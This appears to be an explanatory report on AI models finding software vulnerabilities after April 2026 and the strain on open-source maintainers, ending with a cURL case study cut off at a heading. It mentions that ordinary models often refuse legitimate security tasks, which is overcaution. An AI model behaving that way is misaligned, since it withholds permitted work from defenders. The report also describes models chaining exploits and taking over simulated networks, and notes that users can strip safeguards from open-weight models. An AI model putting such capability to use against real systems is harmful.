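# AI vulnerability discovery and open-source patching since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber

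## How open-source flaws are reported and fixed, and what was claimed in April 2026

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy, change and reuse, usually without paying. Companies build on it because reusing a tested component costs far less than writing one. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, runs most of the world's servers, and countless programs use the FFmpeg library to encode and decode video. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that started a debate about the safety of this shared code. In April 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI presented models for finding security flaws in software. Journalists warned that such models would find flaws in open-source code faster than the small teams that maintain it could fix them.

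A project's maintainers review changes, fix bugs and publish new versions. Some do this as part of a paid job, including the Google and Microsoft employees who help maintain Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Many other maintainers work in their spare time, as the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, wrote in a post that month.

One small project recurs throughout the debate: cURL, a tool that transfers data using web addresses. Its income gives an idea of how lopsided the arrangement can be. heise online, in a *Comment* on overworked developers, counted about 950 backers on one donation platform and 250 on another, where most of the donors were private individuals. Airbnb, a company worth $78 billion, gives between $100 and $500 a month, the same as a British cleaning company. (The sponsor lists do not show the whole of the project's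 finances, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, told the site.)

### From discovery to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to break the security of a system. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and much of the work is telling the two apart. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how cURL handles a suspected vulnerability.

The person who first finds the flaw doesn't need to be a maintainer, and may be a hired researcher, a hobbyist or someone with an AI model and a few spare hours. The finder then sends a private report through HackerOne, a website for handling such reports, where only the finder and cURL's security team can read it.

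The team's seven maintainers handle the report from here, and one of them usually answers within an hour. They then triage it to decide whether it is true, whether it describes a vulnerability and how urgent it is. Triage takes between a few hours and several days, and usually occupies several of the seven. Most reports end at this stage. The team closes those with no security problem and moves ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker.

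A report can describe exactly what the code does and still not describe a vulnerability, because what counts as a vulnerability depends on what the software is meant to protect against. The CNCF's contributors give the example of a program that only an administrator with full control of the machine can run. A report that this administrator can take privileged actions does not show a vulnerability, since the administrator could do so anyway. Someone who knows the project has to make that judgement, and each report can take hours to days.

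If the flaw is real, the maintainers and the finder agree on its severity and draft a first patch. cURL publishes a new version every eight weeks, so most fixes wait for the next one. For flaws of low or medium severity, the team adds the fix to the public code early, without mentioning security, so that there is time to test it. For more severe flaws, the team holds the fix back until about 48 hours before the release, because anyone who reads the public code could work out the flaw from the fix. Only two of about eighty vulnerabilities confirmed over about five years were severe enough to need this delay.

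The maintainers also write an advisory that explains the mistake and lists the affected versions, and they reserve a CVE identifier, the standard number for a disclosed vulnerability in a public database. About a week before the release, they warn the distributors of open-source operating systems, who prepare their own updates. Distributors often have to make a backport, a version of the fix for older releases that people still use. On release day, the team publishes everything together.

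The flaw remains on every machine whose owner has not updated. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and vulnerability research, cites a finding that companies can need over half a year to patch client software on nine in ten of their computers. During this patch gap, attackers can study the fix while many users still run the flawed version. Closing the gap is mostly the job of distributors and users, and maintainers can do little beyond making updates easy to install.

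So the first and last steps can go ahead without a maintainer, but nearly all the steps between them need one. The CNCF's contributors wrote that attention had gone almost entirely to scanning for flaws, while projects were already "completely blocked" on triage. Kubernetes, which has more developed procedures, was getting through more of its triage but had started to get stuck at the next step, writing and releasing fixes.

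Under a convention called coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maintainer privately and waits a set period, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. The secrecy in the meantime is called an embargo. Lbath and colleagues point out that this assumes discoveries are rare enough that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw before the fix is released. One older estimate put the chance of rediscovery at about 5.7% a year for privately held flaws. If many people can run similar models on the same code, that figure is probably too low, and a long embargo protects users less than it used to.

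### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access through Project Glasswing, whose twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source code. Individual maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

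The company committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits can pay for drafting fixes as well as finding flaws, but only the cash can pay for maintainers' time, and it amounted to 4% of the maximum credit commitment.

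According to Anthropic, only the best human experts could still beat AI models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company gave three examples, all already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the model chained several flaws together to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

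These finds caused alarm partly because the method behind them was simple. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, put a project's code on an isolated machine and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They then ran many copies of the model, each on a different file, with a short instruction that amounted to "find a vulnerability". Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected bugs and wrote up what it found. A final copy filtered out trivial results. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

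Carlini and colleagues did not rate the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. They could not yet describe thousands of other findings, but hired security experts reviewed a sample of 198 reports by hand. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. This is good support for the severity claim, though Anthropic chose and paid the reviewers.

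Carlini and colleagues also wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. The work was only weeks old, and Anthropic sent its findings to maintainers only after human review, to avoid flooding them. Carlini and colleagues attributed the small number of fixes to the length of that process. Much of the backlog at launch was therefore still with Anthropic, so the figure did not yet show that maintainers could not keep up.

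OpenAI followed on 14 April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, presented in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The model was a version of GPT-5.4 with further training for security work. Ordinary models often refuse legitimate security tasks that look like attacks, so OpenAI made this one less likely to refuse such tasks. The company also added the ability to analyse compiled programs without their source code, which matters more for commercial software than for open source.

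OpenAI let only customers in the highest tiers of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme request GPT-5.4-Cyber, and began with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It planned to expand the wider programme, which loosened restrictions on its other models, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could join by having a government-issued identity document checked (Willison, 2026).

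OpenAI published no tally of flaws found with GPT-5.4-Cyber. It instead said that Codex Security, a separate tool that scans code and proposes fixes, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 vulnerabilities of critical or high severity. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's "thousands", which counted flaws found rather than fixed. "Contributed to" could also include fixes that took a good deal of human work.

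Anthropic and OpenAI both held that defenders would gain. Carlini and colleagues expected this "eventually", after a transition that might be tumultuous. The companies differed over who should choose the defenders. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Fortune (2026) reported a similar criticism of Anthropic, that a single company was now deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever developed.

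### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview soon after the launch. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute also ran the model on a simulated company network with 32 steps from first entry to full control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

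The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The results are also only indirect evidence about open-source repair, because breaking into a vulnerable network is a different task from reading a library's code and writing a report that its maintainer will accept.

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), assessing the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them. An index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting flaws, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The best models had nearly maxed out Epoch AI's benchmarks for finding flaws, so it looked at real discoveries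 instead and saw a sharp jump at companies with access to the model. But Glasswing had also brought much new money for scanning, and earlier models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In cURL, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found a single low-severity vulnerability.

Epoch AI saw a clearer improvement in the quality of Mythos Preview's output. The model raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, partly because it could check whether a suspected flaw was real by trying to exploit it. This may matter more to maintainers than the model's ability to find flaws, because false alarms take time to triage without making software any safer.

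Sceptics were blunter. Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Schneier on Security, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), was milder, calling the model "a real but incremental step". It added that small steps add up, since models from five years ago could not have found the same flaws even if last year's could. The "incremental" reading fits Epoch AI's evidence on discovery well, and discovery is what generates the reports maintainers receive, but the reading looks too modest for exploitation.

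### The warning in the press

On 17 April Bloomberg published an essay by the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, which also appeared as Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). Stenberg maintains cURL with six others, whom Stokel-Walker calls volunteers. They received 181 reports of bugs or vulnerabilities in 2025, about as many as in the previous two years combined. "Last year was quite intense during periods," said Stenberg, who attributed the rise to tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. The team had received 87 more by 9 April, according to the essay's first paragraphs as copied by the forum user Zorro under the same title (2026). At that pace, they would receive about 325 in the year.

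The thesis, stated in that copy's subtitle, is that Mythos and similar tools can identify vulnerabilities "faster than small teams can fix them, putting the internet at risk". OODA Loop's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* reproduces a version in which the tools put "everybody" at risk.

Later retellings added the detail of ruined weekends. BestHub's *The World's Most Ubiquitous Software Faces an AI‑Driven Bug Tsunami*, a thin secondary source, says Stenberg planned a 50-hour week and then added nights and weekends to deal with reports. It also says Stenberg has worked on cURL full-time since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an all-volunteer team.

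The dates weaken the link between these numbers and the new models. The count of 87 stops on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five days before OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber. The AI behind the reports to cURL was almost entirely older and freely available. The figures also count only the reports received, so they do not show how many were correct or how long the fixes took.

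Open-source maintainers were already under strain. A month before the launch, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described volunteers buried in "AI slop", reports that look plausible but are false or worthless. Axios expected better models to make things worse, and noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. Maintainers have to respond to valid reports too. In April, Stokel-Walker mainly added a forecast of how stronger tools would affect teams already under pressure.

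### How far the capability has spread

That forecast depended on how long access to such tools stayed limited. Anthropic had estimated that another company would release a comparable model in six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, though ten runs per model are too few to show which is better.

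Anthropic had no monopoly on these capabilities, but the comparison somewhat understated its lead over GPT-5.5, because some early tests used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing's partners had. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a newer version in May, it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10.

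Anthropic also widened access itself, adding about 150 organisations in June to the roughly 50 that already had the model (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it opened a three-tier programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models. Meanwhile, products that anyone can buy had become accurate. Lbath and colleagues cite a security firm's check of one commercial agent, Aikido Attack, at about the time Mythos Preview reached its partners, in which 96% of the findings proved valid.

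Open-weight models make restriction harder still. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can download, change and run them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can then no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and a little over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of Opus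 4.6, which had come out four months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

AISI warned that this record could not show whether open-weight developers would also repeat Mythos Preview's jump. An answer came on 14 August, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It held the weights back for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), then released them for download. Z.ai had reused the base model of GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. It wrote in the documentation for *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability developed faster during this training than it had expected.

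Z.ai advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, above the newer American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence, since CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated. Anthropic's tests provide better evidence. GLM-5.3 built complete working exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference too small for Lbath and colleagues to distinguish the two models. They put GLM-5.3's lag behind Mythos Preview at four months, or closer to five when measured to the release of its weights. Across twelve security benchmarks, they found that open-weight models typically lagged by about eight months. Four months may therefore be at the short end of the range, but even an eight-month lag would have made Glasswing's head start short.

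As models become more capable and more widely available, more people can also send reports. Z.ai said its models had found over 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel and Apache projects, and offered maintainers free scans. Another Chinese firm, 360, had announced a rival to Mythos in June, according to Baptista and Chen.

### Five questions

The claim that AI finds flaws faster than small teams can fix them combines several claims that need different evidence. Lbath and colleagues collected 503 statements about the expected consequences of AI vulnerability research and reduced them to seven questions. Five questions are enough to examine the April 2026 claim.

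1. **Are there more reports?** Maintainers can count what arrives, though a raw count includes slop and duplicates.
2. **Are the reports valid?** The measure is the confirmed rate, the share of vulnerability reports that a project accepts as real. False reports waste a maintainer's time, while true ones reveal actual holes and so create more work after triage.
3. **Do the flaws get fixed?** Here the measure is the share fixed by a stated date. The date matters, because a batch of findings sent last week will always look neglected.
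4. **Do fixes take longer than before?** Time to fix runs from the private report to the release of the repair, and it exists only for flaws that somebody has repaired. A team could fix a tenth of its reports as promptly as ever and never touch the rest. Its median time to fix would look healthy while the backlog grew.
5. **Do attackers profit?** A delay harms users only if someone exploits the flaw before the fix reaches their machines.

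The answers may also depend on whose code it is. When Microsoft or Google scans its own products, it can tell its employees to drop other work and deal with the findings. A volunteer project receives whatever reports strangers send, as fast as they can produce them.

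## Theory: when a backlog grows, and whether the flaws run out

The claim that AI finds flaws faster than small teams can fix them is a claim about a queue. The backlog grows when reports arrive faster than a team clears them, and how long it keeps growing depends on how many flaws are left to find.

### The backlog as a queue

A hypothetical team that has 30 hours a week for security reports and needs 4 hours for each can clear 7.5 a week. If 10 arrive every week, the backlog grows by 2.5 a week, or 130 in a year. After nine months, a new report waits more than 90 days before anyone starts on it, which is longer than finders commonly allow before they publish. After a year, the wait is about 17 weeks.

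The same calculation gives a much worse result for a hobby project. If its owner spends two hours a month on it and 30 such reports arrive at once, clearing them takes five years.

Waits lengthen well before arrivals reach the team's capacity of 7.5 reports a week, because reports come in bursts and a team can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. In the simplest textbook model, both the arrivals and the time each report takes vary at random, and the average time from arrival to completion, in weeks, is 1 divided by the difference between weekly capacity and weekly arrivals. A report takes about three days on average at 5 arrivals a week, two weeks at 7, and four weeks at 7.25. Increasing arrivals by 40%, from 5 to 7, makes the average delay five times as long, although the team still clears everything it receives. Longer waits are therefore a warning sign, but they don't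 prove that a team has permanently fallen behind.

False reports and duplicates use up the same 30 hours. Suppose a false report takes one hour to reject, while a real one takes eight hours to triage, fix and release. Ten reports a week, one of them real, take 17 hours, and the team keeps up. If finders get better tools and five of the ten are real, the reports take 45 hours, and the team falls behind. A higher confirmed rate reduces wasted work but can increase total work, so the drop in false alarms that Epoch AI saw with Mythos Preview may not reduce maintainers' workload.

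A team can also try to spend less time on each report. Open Source Security (2026) estimates, from its author's experience rather than data, that a report under embargo takes easily ten times the effort of an ordinary bug. It proposes handling flaws of low and medium severity in public, as ordinary bugs. If the estimate is right, moving half of a team's embargoed reports to the public bug tracker would cut the total work by 45%. One objection is that attackers can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. Open Source Security replies that attackers can chain ordinary bugs too, and that a team can raise the severity when someone finds a clever chain.

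### Who pays for each step

The queue model includes only the maintainers' hours. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) also include the finder's work and split the cost of searching for flaws into five terms.

| Cost | What it pays for | What it grows with | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Running the model and its tools | Number of runs | The finder |
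| Validation | Reproducing candidates, rejecting false ones and duplicates | All candidates, true or false | The finder, or the maintainer if the finder skips it |
| Impact | Showing that an attacker could use the flaw | Real flaws | Either |
| Packaging | Writing tests, a patch and an explanation | Real flaws | Either |
| Triage and release | Setting priorities, reviewing, disclosing and shipping the fix | Real flaws | The maintainer |

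Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of an accepted fix by adding the costs of generation, validation, packaging and triage, then dividing the total by the number of real flaws among the candidates. Cheaper models directly reduce only the cost of generation. If people respond by producing many more candidates, most of them false, validation costs rise and each accepted fix can cost more than before.

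Anthropic searched the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent its developer, Mozilla, 112 reports, of which 22 proved to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking then costs $255 to $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability. If the model runs cost $5,000 to $20,000 in all, generating the reports adds $227 to $909 per vulnerability. Anthropic's account did not include the checking hours or the model costs, so these figures rest on assumptions and show only that checking could easily cost as much as searching. Some of the other 90 reports may still have described bugs worth fixing.

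A company can budget for the hours spent checking reports, but volunteer maintainers do this work unpaid, on nights and weekends. Pesoli and colleagues therefore propose judging AI discovery in open source by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. If the team in the example spends four hours on every report, it produces one fix per four hours when all reports are real, and one per twenty hours when only a fifth are.

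This measure favours curated reports, which the sender has checked and selected, often adding a proposed fix. It penalises large batches of AI findings unless the sender has done the same work on each one. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source software to pay for generation, validation and packaging before they contact a project. Pesoli and Cavallaro are affiliated with Bynario, a company they cite as an early example of AI-assisted vulnerability work, which might well profit from such an arrangement. Their reasoning holds regardless of that affiliation, because someone has to do the work and maintainers have the least time for it.

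Pesoli and colleagues' measure also has weaknesses. It treats trivial and critical fixes alike, and a project can accept a change that does little for security. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, a blog post by a security consultancy, describes such a case in OpenSC, a smart card library. A proposed change replaced a function partly because automated scanners kept flagging it. One participant on a security mailing list took this as an attempt to stop the reports, which the maintainers might have made without thinking the code any safer. The measure would count the change as a success even if it did little for security.

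### Whether the flaws run out

A backlog that grows this year could shrink next year if old code runs out of flaws. People disagreed about whether it would long before the AI models existed. Lbath and colleagues found some practitioners who expect the surge to end once AI has gone through existing code, and others who argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never catch up.

Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, argued that the US government's choice between disclosing the flaws it knew of and keeping them for spying depended on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix takes away a flaw an attacker could have used. If they are plentiful, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so fixing the ones defenders find hardly slows attackers down.

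Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but not equally hard to find. The serious Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for two years, then two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Fixing the easy flaws is therefore worthwhile even when many hard ones remain, because other people are likely to find the easy ones too.

In an August 2014 speech, which Kill Screen reproduces, Dan Geer, another security researcher, leaned towards the view that flaws are sparse. He argued that removing one flaw is a clear improvement if there are six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand. He believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them. But he added that machine-written code might change the analysis, in a direction that was not yet clear.

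Rescorla had already looked for signs of depletion in the 2005 article *Is finding security holes a good idea?* Rescorla used a model in which people find a fixed share of the remaining flaws each period, so the discovery rate falls exponentially. With N flaws at the start and a share b found per month, the rate after t months is N × b × e^(−bt).

The first months of a surge in discoveries are weak evidence of how many flaws remain. In a hypothetical example, one program has 1,000 flaws, and searchers find 10% of the remaining ones each month. Another has 100,000 flaws, and searchers find 0.1% of the remaining ones each month. Both programs start at 100 discoveries a month, but after a year the first yields about 30 a month and the second yields 99.

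Rescorla used data from a public vulnerability database as of May 2003 to follow four programs from their release. They ranged from FreeBSD 4.0, with 39 known flaws, to Windows NT 4.0, with 111. Linear and exponential fits showed no significant decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. When Rescorla instead grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. This does not show that the rate was constant, since 39 flaws over three years could easily hide a trend. The data also don't measure how hard people were searching.

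Ozment and Schechter (2006) observed a decline in flaw discoveries in OpenBSD after years of audits, according to Lbath and colleagues. Mythos Preview later found a flaw in OpenBSD that had survived for 27 years. Both results would make sense if the auditors were using up the flaws their own methods could reveal, leaving others that required a different kind of search.

Searchers may also run out of money before they run out of flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite Böhme and Falk (2020) on the "exponential cost" of discovery by fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. With an exponential cost, each time searchers double their budget, they find only about as many additional flaws as they did with the previous doubling. Lbath and colleagues used the history of fuzzing and audits to draw a scenario in which AI discoveries peak and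 then halve every 10 to 24 months. But they took the timing of the peak from three practitioners' forecasts, so the scenario isn't independent evidence that discoveries will peak.

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested estimating the number of undiscovered flaws the way biologists count frogs in a pond. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. The software equivalent is to compare two independent searches of the same code. If one search finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50 and they have 10 in common, the estimated total is about 190. If they have 30 in common, it is about 66. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is a poor assumption for software. Two similar AI models will probably find the same easy flaws, which will make the estimate too low.

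Geer also proposed watching the rate of patches, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015). A steady rate might mean that flaws are too dense for patching to diminish them. Another commenter objected that most security patches they had seen were for newly released code, so a steady rate could instead reflect a steady supply of new mistakes.

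New code keeps adding flaws. Geer (2019), in *Curves of Error*, multiplied 100 billion lines of code by 40 flaws per thousand lines to get four billion new flaws a year, only some of which would be vulnerabilities. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that a single sweep of old code could not end the problem. *Vulns are sparse, code is dense*, an essay by Errata Security (2016), offers a way to reconcile the two camps. Intensive research can make individual projects such as OpenSSL and Chrome safer, because the flaws in each are sparse, but the world's code as a whole is too large and changes too quickly for the same approach to work. This position seems the most plausible for open source, where a few famous projects get most of the scrutiny and many small ones get almost none.

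### Removing whole classes of flaws

If flaws don't run out when fixed one by one, a team can try to remove the cause of many at once. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argued for this in July 2026 in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. Gaynor once helped a team with a few hundred thousand lines of old code in which every database query was open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into the query. The team wrote a single safe function for running queries, switched every query to it without reviewing each one, and added an automatic check that rejected any other method. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two and kept them from coming back.

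Teams overloaded with reports may feel they have no time for such projects. Gaynor replies that they should accept slower individual fixes for a while. Suppose the team with 30 hours and 10 reports a week spends 10 of those hours trying to eliminate a class of flaws that causes half its reports. It now clears only 5 reports a week, and after 12 weeks its backlog is 60 instead of 30. If the project then succeeds, arrivals drop to 5 a week. After week 18 the backlog is smaller than it would have been without the project, and by week 36 it is gone, when it would otherwise have reached 90.

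The result depends on finding a class of flaws that large and removing it with that little work. According to Gaynor, six of the ten most common causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 would allow a systemic fix. But errors in deciding who may do what depend on the purpose of the particular program, and Pesoli and colleagues point out that they often share no pattern a tool could match. Memory errors do form a class, and some languages prevent them, but an old C project would have to move its code to one of those languages. Lbath and colleagues found that AI models had so far translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust, one such language. A small team that agrees with Gaynor may therefore lack the means to follow the advice.

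### What each model predicts

| If this holds | The records should show |
|---|---|
| Reports exceed a team's capacity | Newer batches have a lower share fixed at the same age, and the number of open reports keeps rising |
| The team is busy but within capacity | Waits lengthen and vary more, but the backlog stops growing |
| Checking is the scarce resource, as Pesoli and colleagues argue | Curated reports lead to fixes more often than unchecked bulk reports, and cost fewer maintainer-hours per fix |
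| Flaws are sparse | Under steady searching, a project's findings fall, and separate finders increasingly report the same flaws |
| Flaws are plentiful | Findings keep up with spending on searches, and separate finders seldom overlap |
| Flaws are sparse in each project but code is dense | Findings fall in heavily searched projects while the total for all software stays high |
| Removing classes works, as Gaynor argues | Reports of one kind drop after a project removes their cause, and stay low |

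A rising total of disclosed vulnerabilities would fit several of these rows, since it could come from more searchers, better tools or more new code. Figures for single projects are more informative, but only if the amount of searching is known, because findings can fall when a company stops paying for scans even though the flaws remain.

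## A case report: what cURL's records show

cURL offers the best-documented test of these predictions. Stenberg has counted the project's security reports for years, and he publishes the counts on a blog and in a weekly email called *Daniel's week*. They are one maintainer's running notes, with rounded rates and some missing weeks, but they run from the worst of the AI slop in 2025 to 5 December 2026.

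### From slop to good reports

cURL received 181 reports in 2025, or three to four a week, and late in the year fewer than 5% of them described a real vulnerability. In *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, Stenberg counted six reports, of which two were slop and one was real. He counted twelve more in the 20 December edition, none of them valid, and another nine in the 27 December edition, with one confirmed. Some of these took a long time to disprove, and one ran to 736 lines.

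People had already used AI tools to find real vulnerabilities too, including all three that were awaiting publication on 13 December. Some good reports came in by email, so the HackerOne counts make the period look a little worse than it was.

At the end of January 2026, the team closed its bug bounty to remove the incentive to send invented reports. The programme had paid outsiders over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The team also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 that reports had become rarer, though some slop still arrived. The team received only eight reports that month, one of them real, according to the 27 February issue.

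The GitHub experiment lasted less than a month. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg called it a mistake, and on 1 March the team went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. New reports began arriving immediately, but now hardly any were slop.

The number of reports recovered after cURL stopped paying bounties, so money can't have been the main reason people sent them. Slop reports did not return, as the team had hoped when it ended the payments. But AI models were improving during the same months, and it is unclear from cURL's records whether the slop stopped because the bounty ended or because the models got better.

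Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* on 18 April that cURL was receiving a report every 20 hours on average. Four days later, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gave a confirmed rate of 15–16%, slightly above the 2024 level. He thought almost every report now involved AI, judging by the wording and the very detailed duplicates.

Confirmed vulnerabilities therefore grew much faster than reports. At 3.5 reports a week and a 5% confirmation rate, the team would confirm one vulnerability about every six weeks. At 8.4 reports and 15.5%, it would confirm 1.3 a week, over seven times as many. The true increase was probably smaller, because the 2025 rate leaves out the good reports that came by email.

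Good reports also take longer to judge. An invented report usually fails at the first check, because the function it names doesn't exist or the crash it describes doesn't happen. When a report passes that check, the maintainers have to work out whether a real application could reach the faulty code in the way described, whether an attacker would gain anything from it, and whether the documentation already warns against it.

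Stenberg noted in slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that better reports take more time. He called AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. That leaves the hardest part of triage to the maintainers. Writing the fix is usually quick once they confirm a flaw.

### The Mythos scan in May

Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview through a Linux Foundation programme but never got access. Someone else ran the scan for him, and he received the results on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the results listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

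cURL's security team spent some hours on the five and agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that cURL's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan also turned up about twenty further bugs that the model itself did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost all of those were genuine.

Stenberg compared this with the AI tools that had searched cURL before, mainly Codex Security and the products of two security companies, AISLE and Zeropath. Over eight to ten months, those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more problems than they did, or more advanced ones.

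The comparison is a little unfair to the model, as he acknowledged. The earlier tools had already found the easy bugs, and one scan was compared with months of runs. Still, the result gave no sign that cURL had many serious flaws that only Mythos Preview could find.

### Strain, and a month without reports

By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that, as a result, he was working more than his usual 50 hours a week and spending nearly all of his days on security reports. He added that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time and that he was worried about his teammates.

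He thought the pressure was mainly mental. The team could have ignored the reports, but it felt responsible for software that people have installed perhaps thirty billion times. Even unexamined reports were a burden, because any of them might be real.

Stenberg asked companies that use cURL to buy support contracts so the project could pay more developers, but he expected little to come of it. He wrote that existing contracts already let "some of us" work on cURL full-time. Press reports that describe the other six maintainers as volunteers may therefore be wrong about some of them.

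When Stenberg wrote this, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the June release. By *Daniel's week* of 5 June there were thirteen, and the release had 18, a record at the time. According to AISLE (2026), his article reporting that the Mythos scan had found little set off a wave of research into cURL. If so, the article added to his workload.

The team accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly their best project decision in a long while. He ignored a report that one person emailed him anyway. The maintainers felt relieved within days. They took time off and went back to reviewing new features and filling gaps in the documentation, which security work had pushed aside.

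He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried, though perhaps few of them had noticed.

Reports didn't flood in at once in August, although finders could then send everything they had saved up. In *Daniel's week* of 23 August, Stenberg wrote that only a few reports were trickling in and that the team had confirmed nothing new for a week. Other security teams he belongs to had seen no real slowdown in July, so people were still searching for flaws, though some may have turned to other projects. Nobody knows whether attackers found anything in cURL in July, but Stenberg thought it unlikely.

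### Twenty-four vulnerabilities in one release

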